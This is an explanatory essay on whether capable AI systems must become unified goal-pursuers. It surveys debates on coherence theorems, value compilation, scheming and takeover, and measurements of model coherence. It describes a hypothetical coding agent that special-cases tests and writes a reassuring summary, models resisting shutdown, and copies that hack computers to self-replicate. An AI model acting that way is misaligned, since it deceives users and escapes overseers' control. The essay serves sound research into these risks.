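For safety, it may not matter much how a system divides this work. Raemon (2022) argues this in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, through a fictionalised conversation with Wentworth. Raemon imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve gaining resources, because resources help with almost any difficult task. Most of these plans would harm people in gaining those resources, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. The danger is therefore in the list before any agent chooses or acts. If this is right, any process that finds sufficiently powerful plans is dangerous, including one that only answers questions or only recombines skills.

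Raemon argued that asking for 100 plans and throwing out the harmful ones may not work, because people may not be able to recognise the harmful ones and good plans may be far too rare to appear among 100. In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, disputed the second point. He argued that if people can tell good plans from bad, training can use their judgements to find good ones, even if only one plan in ten billion is good. Oliver Habryka answered that if judging a plan takes ten hours, judging even 100 million of them would take more than 100,000 years. Steinhardt pointed out that people can also say which of two failures is closer to success, which is how researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

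A commenter called JBlack pointed out that mistakes by the judge are harder to overcome. Suppose one plan in ten billion is good, the rest are harmful, and the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. The judge will then approve about 10,000 harmful plans for every good one. Steinhardt suggested double-checking, but JBlack doubted that the checks would be independent.

Soares added that some plans are too large to write down. If each of 20 experiments has ten possible results, and the next experiment depends on all the results so far, a complete plan needs about 10²⁰ branches. A usable plan would have to include something that reasons about each result as it arrives, and developers would then have to make that reasoner safe. Soares allowed that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without such a reasoner.

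Ngo objected that Raemon's argument has the same structure whatever the task is. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but he saw nothing in it to show whether it holds for curing cancer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a powerful, general AI might seek resources even to become the best at chess. Ngo agreed, but said he was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be.

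Ngo hoped that AI's strengths would differ from ours. He pointed out that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might be much better at science than at taking over the world. Ngo accepted that this would stop being reassuring once systems were general enough to take over anyway.

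Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is separate from the August bound on zeta zeros, supports his guess about that task because the argument doesn't require anyone to gain power. But another commenter, DaemonicSigil, had already suggested that a safe system could probably prove the hypothesis because the problem is isolated from the real world. The proof is therefore much weaker evidence that such a system could cure cancer or run a company.

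The plans a search finds also depend on the components it can combine. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* compared searching for a chemical mixture that cures cancer with searching for a computer program that does so. A mixture could seize power only if it contained something like tiny robots, which would be far more complicated than a drug. A program has to affect the outside world to treat anyone, so it is already closer to seeking power. The same should be true of a library of skills. One that includes programming, persuasion and trading might contain a combination that could overthrow a government, while a library of cooking techniques would not.

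### Search in training, reactions in use

Some systems are hard to classify because the search happened before anyone used them. Suppose a training program tries millions of routes through a warehouse and stores the best turn at each junction. The finished robot looks up each turn without doing any search of its own.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. Selection tries many options, scores them and keeps the best. Control follows one path and corrects it along the way. A heat-seeking missile, for example, may track its target with a simple model and set its course with a formula, without comparing alternatives. Demski notes that a search often produces a good controller, so the two can be stages in making one system. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the warehouse robot isn't an optimiser, even though its training program is.

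If a fallen shelf blocks an aisle, a robot following stored turns will still turn into it, while a planner would avoid it. But training on warehouses with blocked aisles could teach the robot to react to them, so a reactive system with varied enough training may be hard to tell from a planner. A new destination is also a useful test, because the stored turns won't help unless training covered many destinations and the robot learned to take the destination as an input.

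A reactive system can also choose its next skill by steering, which means doing whatever seems to bring the goal closer. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, thinks this description fits best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course with small corrections, but a school student who wants to become one first has to choose between plans. Steering is likely to fail when the only good route first leads away from the goal. Ngo also suggests that the standards people use to choose between plans may come from steering, because people keep adjusting their lives to fit their idea of who they are. If so, even deliberate planning may serve a process that isn't a search.

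Demski thinks a controller could pursue the wrong outcome very effectively, but not by planning a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He cautions that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident of this.

A system that only reacts might still produce a dangerous plan. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical language model that has no goals and can't think ahead for more than a few seconds. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model responds with a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, has it write code for each one, and runs the code. Veedrac suggests that this program could grow into a powerful agent if the user ran it. The model proposed it only because training had made the model good at finding effective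 answers, such as building an agent.

One commenter on the essay rejects the idea that agency and optimisation power are independent, and objects that the essay presents an intuition as if it were an argument. The essay's story does assume a lot, including that the program would work. But the user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it, and the model does nothing to change the user's mind, though a system that was planning to make paperclips would have a reason to try.

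## Whether competent systems must be unified consequentialists

Even if hard, unfamiliar problems do require some means-ends reasoning, whether in a chain of thought, in a harness or inside a network, that reasoning need not always serve the same goals. A restaurant cook can plan a pie at noon and a holiday in the evening, and the holiday doesn't have to benefit the restaurant.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes the claim that a system pursues some outcome in every training episode, or individual task, from the claim that it pursues the same outcome in all of them. The first doesn't imply the second, because the outcome could differ between episodes. The essay criticises a post by two researchers, Gillen and Barnett, who expect powerful AI to steer toward outcomes, and concludes that their arguments support the first claim at best.

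People who accept the second claim base their arguments on the requirements of consistency, conflicts among a system's own heuristics, and what a system would do if it thought about its goals.

### What coherence theorems require

Suppose the cook has a haddock, but she prefers cod to haddock, pollock to cod, and haddock to pollock. A fishmonger who knows this can charge her £1 for each swap. After three swaps, she has her haddock back and is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

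By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, if an agent's choices between gambles never go in circles and meet a few similar conditions, every outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and others have used such results, known as coherence theorems, to argue that a powerful AI would not waste resources as the cook does, and so would behave as if it were maximising one consistent utility function.

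Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Yet nobody would say that the robot is pursuing a goal. Even the cook might be coherent if she values spending a morning swapping fish. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that if coherence is compatible with every behaviour, it can't rule out behaviour without goals.

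*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but replies that it matters whether the utility function is a useful model. The twitching robot's function only lists its twitches, so nobody could use it to predict anything new. If a short utility function predicts a wide range of behaviour, that is evidence of a goal. Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence creates pressure toward goals, even if it doesn't logically require them. Training is one plausible source of this pressure. Reinforcement learning that scores results will penalise an agent for going in circles, so an agent trained this way is unlikely to keep swapping fish.

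This repairs much of the argument within a single task, but it gives less reason to expect the same trade-offs across different tasks. Suppose an assistant spends $20 to save an hour on one job and refuses to spend $5 to save an hour on another. If both jobs share a budget, the assistant could save an hour for $15 less by spending on the second job instead, so whoever controls the budget has a reason to correct it. If the jobs belong to two customers who value their time differently, there may be nothing to correct. The pressure for one set of trade-offs should therefore be strongest where tasks share money, computing power or time.

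Joe Carlsmith adds that the theorems allow an agent's utility function to change over time. Someone might refuse to tell a lie today even though this will lead her to tell five lies next week. She isn't minimising the number of lies she tells in her life, but her preferences can be perfectly consistent at each moment. Today she cares about not lying today, and next week she will care about not lying then. Carlsmith also asks how much an agent would lose by being open to money pumps. He thinks charm and energy matter far more to people's success than avoiding money pumps does.

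### From many heuristics to one goal

*Value Formation*, by Thane Ruthenis, describes how a bundle of heuristics might turn into a single goal. In his model, each heuristic has a strength that helps decide the outcome when two conflict. Training then adds general-purpose search. Ruthenis doesn't expect training to aim this search directly at whatever earns reward, because the heuristics contain know-how that the search can't yet access, and bypassing them would make the agent perform worse. At first, the heuristics control the search, much as fear can stop a person from even considering a plan.

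The search then begins to analyze the heuristics by recording when each one activates, simulating how it would respond in other situations, and inferring what it tends to bring about. For example, the search finds that a set of chess heuristics is aimed at winning games.

Next, the agent looks for a broader goal behind several narrow ones, which Ruthenis calls value compilation. In his example, a vain man grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows and likes both. He eventually concludes that he values status, and would then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. The broad goal replaces the narrow ones, so it can lead to actions they would have ruled out. A woman who recoils from killing might decide that she really wants fewer deaths, and then be willing to kill a serial killer.

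Ruthenis gives several reasons why an agent would do this. If heuristics take turns controlling the search, the agent works against its own earlier and later plans. Reading through a long list of rules for particular contexts is slow. Broad goals also remain usable in unfamiliar places, where the cues that trigger narrow rules may be missing.

These reasons have less force for a system made of recombined skills. The cook uses one technique to make sauce smooth and another to make pastry crisp, and the two seldom conflict. When both need her attention at once, she needs a way to choose between them, which is much less than a goal for her whole life. A system with good learned routing also doesn't have to search through all its skills. A general rule such as "do what the user asks, within these limits" still applies in unfamiliar situations, although it sets a different goal each time.

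Ruthenis decides that a skill such as folding a blanket should count as a small value that takes part in compilation, but that it would be too weak to have much influence. If most of a system's skills are like that, the system could have thousands of them and very little to compile.

He also concedes that the order of experiences matters, so someone who learns to love pictures of spiders before meeting many real ones may end up with different values from someone who does both at once. An agent may also decide to stop compiling and accept some inconsistency, which he says is how people come to follow fixed moral rules. He grants that the process may end with a short list of values that don't fully fit together.

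Ruthenis describes the compiled values of a language model with fixed weights as mental constructs, distinct from the heuristics that training built in. If so, a goal the model works out in one conversation should be gone in the next, unless the model saves it to memory or further training reinforces it.

Some researchers argue that training would favour a single goal because "pursue X" is simpler to represent than "pursue X only in these situations". *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that many goals have built-in limits. Baking bread and winning a particular chess match, for example, both have an obvious end. An assistant with a hidden long-term goal would also have more to do. Beyond forming a goal for each request, as an ordinary assistant does, it would have to derive that goal from its long-term one and watch for a chance to take over.

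### Reflection on one's own goals

A system that can think about itself might notice that its goals change from task to task. Almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent this, because a future version with a different goal won't pursue the present one. The system could therefore try to make a goal it picked up during one task permanent.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes having some reason to do something from having enough reason overall. Anyone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people care about other things more. Likewise, a model might pursue a user's goal only because it values being helpful and harmless, which gives it no reason to keep the goal after the user has finished.

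Ngo has suggested another route, in which a mind gradually replaces its many values with fewer and simpler ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which gives up some common moral intuitions in exchange for a simple principle. The essay's reply is that the last remaining value could be corrigibility, a willingness to accept human correction, which is hard to express as a preference for any particular outcome.

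A system that reflects on its own habits also needs a standard to judge them by. In a dialogue, Gillen imagines an AI that learned to do research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It might notice that it never comes up with certain kinds of idea, and practise until it did. But if it valued the style for its own sake, it would plausibly keep it even after finding that the style made its research worse. On this account, reflection removes habits that get in the way of a goal. If a system's standard is to do each task as its user wants, reflection could make it much better at every task without merging the tasks into one project.

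### Separate services and a shared planner

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that AI could reach superhuman ability at every task without any single agent doing them all. He pictured a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job. One service would develop new ones, which would let the collection take on unfamiliar work. A city that wanted a bridge might get designs from one service, load tests from a second and cost estimates from a third, and people would choose among the results. Grace notes that Drexler also makes an argument about coherence related to Shah's.

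The main doubt about this picture is whether dividing the work is too inefficient. A design service that never sees the cost estimates will produce many useless designs, and somebody has to remember why the city rejected the last proposal. Customers may pay more for one agent that manages the whole project. Claude's work on zeta zeros combined the two approaches, with subagents doing separate jobs and one coordinator keeping track of the overall goal. But an agent that manages a whole project still isn't a unified consequentialist, because its goal changes with the next customer's project.

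The ability to plan can itself be a shared tool, which a system can use for different goals without having a permanent one. Like Wentworth, Carlsmith infers from people's success at unfamiliar tasks that they have a general ability to plan. He calls it a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine" and expects AI that can handle a similar range of tasks to have one too.

What Carlsmith calls a clean system would keep this engine separate from the goals it serves, but real systems may be messier. He connects messiness with brittle behaviour that looks purposeful only until circumstances change. A person may take a biscuit without deciding to, just because she walks past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, though the same instincts could fail with cryptocurrency. Because explicit reasoning and instinct each have advantages,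 even very advanced AI may use plenty of both.

Whether competent systems must be unified consequentialists affects how easily an AI could scheme. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him slower and gentler with the animals. If an AI's values and abilities are mixed in this way, one with a hidden goal may not perform as well as one that likes its work.

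Carlsmith also tentatively suggests that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than an AI's tasks do, because an assistant can be helpful mostly out of habit, without calculating the consequences of its good behaviour.

### Planning in some contexts and habits in others

Gillen's dialogue with mattmacdermott is the most detailed exchange on whether planning can stay inside one domain. The two consider an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning, which requires it to set objectives, break them into smaller ones, and revise its plans when experiments fail. They ask whether such an AI would also break into a server to use its GPUs if it ran short of computing power.

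mattmacdermott doesn't think this follows. An AI that learned from human examples might mainly combine humanlike tactics in new ways. Within research, this would add up to consequentialist behaviour, but stealing GPUs might never come up as an option if the examples didn't include it. The AI could know exactly how to break into a server without drawing on that knowledge when it plans research. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead and tell jokes by repeating ones it had heard. He expects AI to improve largely by storing more useful habits that work better together, with no more search than before.

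Gillen thinks that research requires so much generality that an AI capable of it could also work out how to get hold of GPUs. Researchers constantly find that they lack some knowledge, look for it, and use it in their plans. An AI that has practised this in thousands of settings should also apply it to whatever it already knows about servers. Gillen claims that in any truly novel six-month project, he could find more than ten steps that are further from the AI's training data than getting hold of GPUs. If so, an AI that couldn't generalise that far couldn't do the research.

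mattmacdermott had no refutation of this, but he later questioned whether a model can search everything it knows. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother and yet be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, so what it can find depends on how it stored the fact. He also imagined training a model to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". He expected it to learn a simple separate rule, with no planning about how to say "blah". Gillen came to agree in this one-word case. They still disagreed about larger habits, which Gillen expected a system's general problem-solving to override whenever they got in its way.

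Gillen's comparison of steps is a good reason to think that a capable researcher could devise the theft. It is weaker evidence that the AI would carry it out, since developers can also penalise theft in training. The two agree that the AI's tendency to steal is what matters. The chess network that overlooked thousands of winning moves shows that a habit can persist alongside working look-ahead and sometimes override it. But that network can't detect and correct its own habits, whereas Gillen expects a good researcher to do so.

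### Carlsmith's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a different reason to expect trouble from an AI with a huge mixture of preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI will probably have at least one preference that nothing can fully satisfy. A little more matter and energy would always serve that preference slightly better, so the AI as a whole would always want more.

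Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, agrees that AI may well have strange motivations and that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of almost no value to humans. But he argues that one insatiable drive gives an AI only some reason to seize power, which other motives may outweigh. The AI may also be fairly content as it is, dislike the methods it would have to use, or fear the results of failure. The drive would be decisive if taking over had almost no downside for the AI, but Carlsmith doubts that it would, especially for AI of intermediate ability.

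He takes more seriously the possibility that companies will deliberately build AI to pursue long-term results, since they will want systems that can, for example, make money over several years. But they will want the AI to do this when instructed, and different copies will receive different instructions. A copy that runs a shop wouldn't have to care about the shop for its own sake. It could run the shop well because following its instructions requires it, much as a virtuous person may work tirelessly to save children because virtue requires it.

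Safety would then depend on the AI rejecting certain actions, and Carlsmith thinks this approach can tolerate more error than one that relies on giving the AI perfect goals. A program can recognise photographs of cats reliably even if its concept of a cat is slightly odd. The oddity matters much more when the program is asked for the most catlike image possible. He thinks refusing to lie is more like recognising a cat. An AI might be guided by what he calls "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in a few strange cases, and still refuse the lies that matter.

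Relying on prohibitions has known weaknesses. An AI that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying, and the more routes it has, the less each prohibition helps, a problem called the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI that gives a prohibition too little weight will also break it under pressure, while one that gives it too much could be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power, so in his reply he mainly disputes their confidence in disaster.

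### Are current models coherent?

Researchers have measured how consistent models' preferences and mistakes are. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made 18 open and 5 proprietary language models choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for circular preferences like the cook's. Random choices would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest.

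They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The method treats the value of each outcome as an average plus random variation, so the model usually picks the outcome with the higher average, but not always. These functions predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

Shah's objection is weaker here than against the twitching robot, because one score per outcome predicts a large number of comparisons. The larger models do seem to have orderly preferences when asked. However, people who write about good and bad outcomes rank many of them similarly, and a model could learn that ranking as it learns other facts. Unified consequentialism would require the same ranking to guide the model when it fixes code or books a flight, and the comparisons don't show whether it does.

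Other evidence points toward less coherence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average answer is right, so its error-incoherence is 1. If a model alternates between 11 and 15, bias contributes 9 and variance contributes 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

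The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer about hard questions, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

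Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

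The researchers suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs could have an error-incoherence near 1 if its few mistakes were random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. He also points out that in the Gemma 3 family, larger models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

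The result on long reasoning is still informative, because errors that vary between attempts are unlikely to come from a fixed hidden aim. But the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing in them. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as theory predicts, so a harness that combines attempts may be more consistent than the model alone.

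An incoherent system can also be powerful. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* reports Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. To use made-up numbers, an agent with an ability of 100 that applies half of it coherently would then outperform one with an ability of 40 that applies all of it coherently.

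### Deception as one of the parts

A system doesn't need a single lifelong goal to deceive people. Deception draws on ordinary skills, such as guessing what someone believes, predicting what they will check, and telling a consistent story. Human writing contains many examples of all three, so a language model has many chances to learn them. Suppose a coding agent has to pass a set of tests by evening and can't fix the last bug. It knows how to write a special case that satisfies the tests and a summary that reassures the user. If it combines the two, it deceives the user in pursuit of a goal that lasts only until evening.

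Carlsmith's reading of the incidents so far mostly fits this pattern. When models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they usually did so to finish a task, to serve a goal in the prompt, or for familiar reasons such as being helpful. He allows that some may have come to pursue power or survival for its own sake. He sees no especially worrying case yet of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but says this could change fast.

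A longer deception requires later copies of a model to keep hiding what an earlier copy hid. If the copies get their goals only from their prompts, they may have no reason to do so. One commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes how this obstacle could disappear. A typo in a prompt gives one copy the sole goal of making paperclips. That copy hacks into other computers and starts more copies there, giving each the same prompt and a note on progress so far. Eventually the copies build a new system that has this goal in every context.

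The story assumes that the first copy is a skilled hacker and that nobody stops it in time. But until the last step, every goal in it comes from a prompt, and the copies still act as one agent. Another commenter proposed keeping a system's earlier reasoning out of its later inputs, because that reasoning could contain goals the system had set for itself. This rule would hinder agents that work on a project for days, since they rely on notes from their earlier work to know what to do next.
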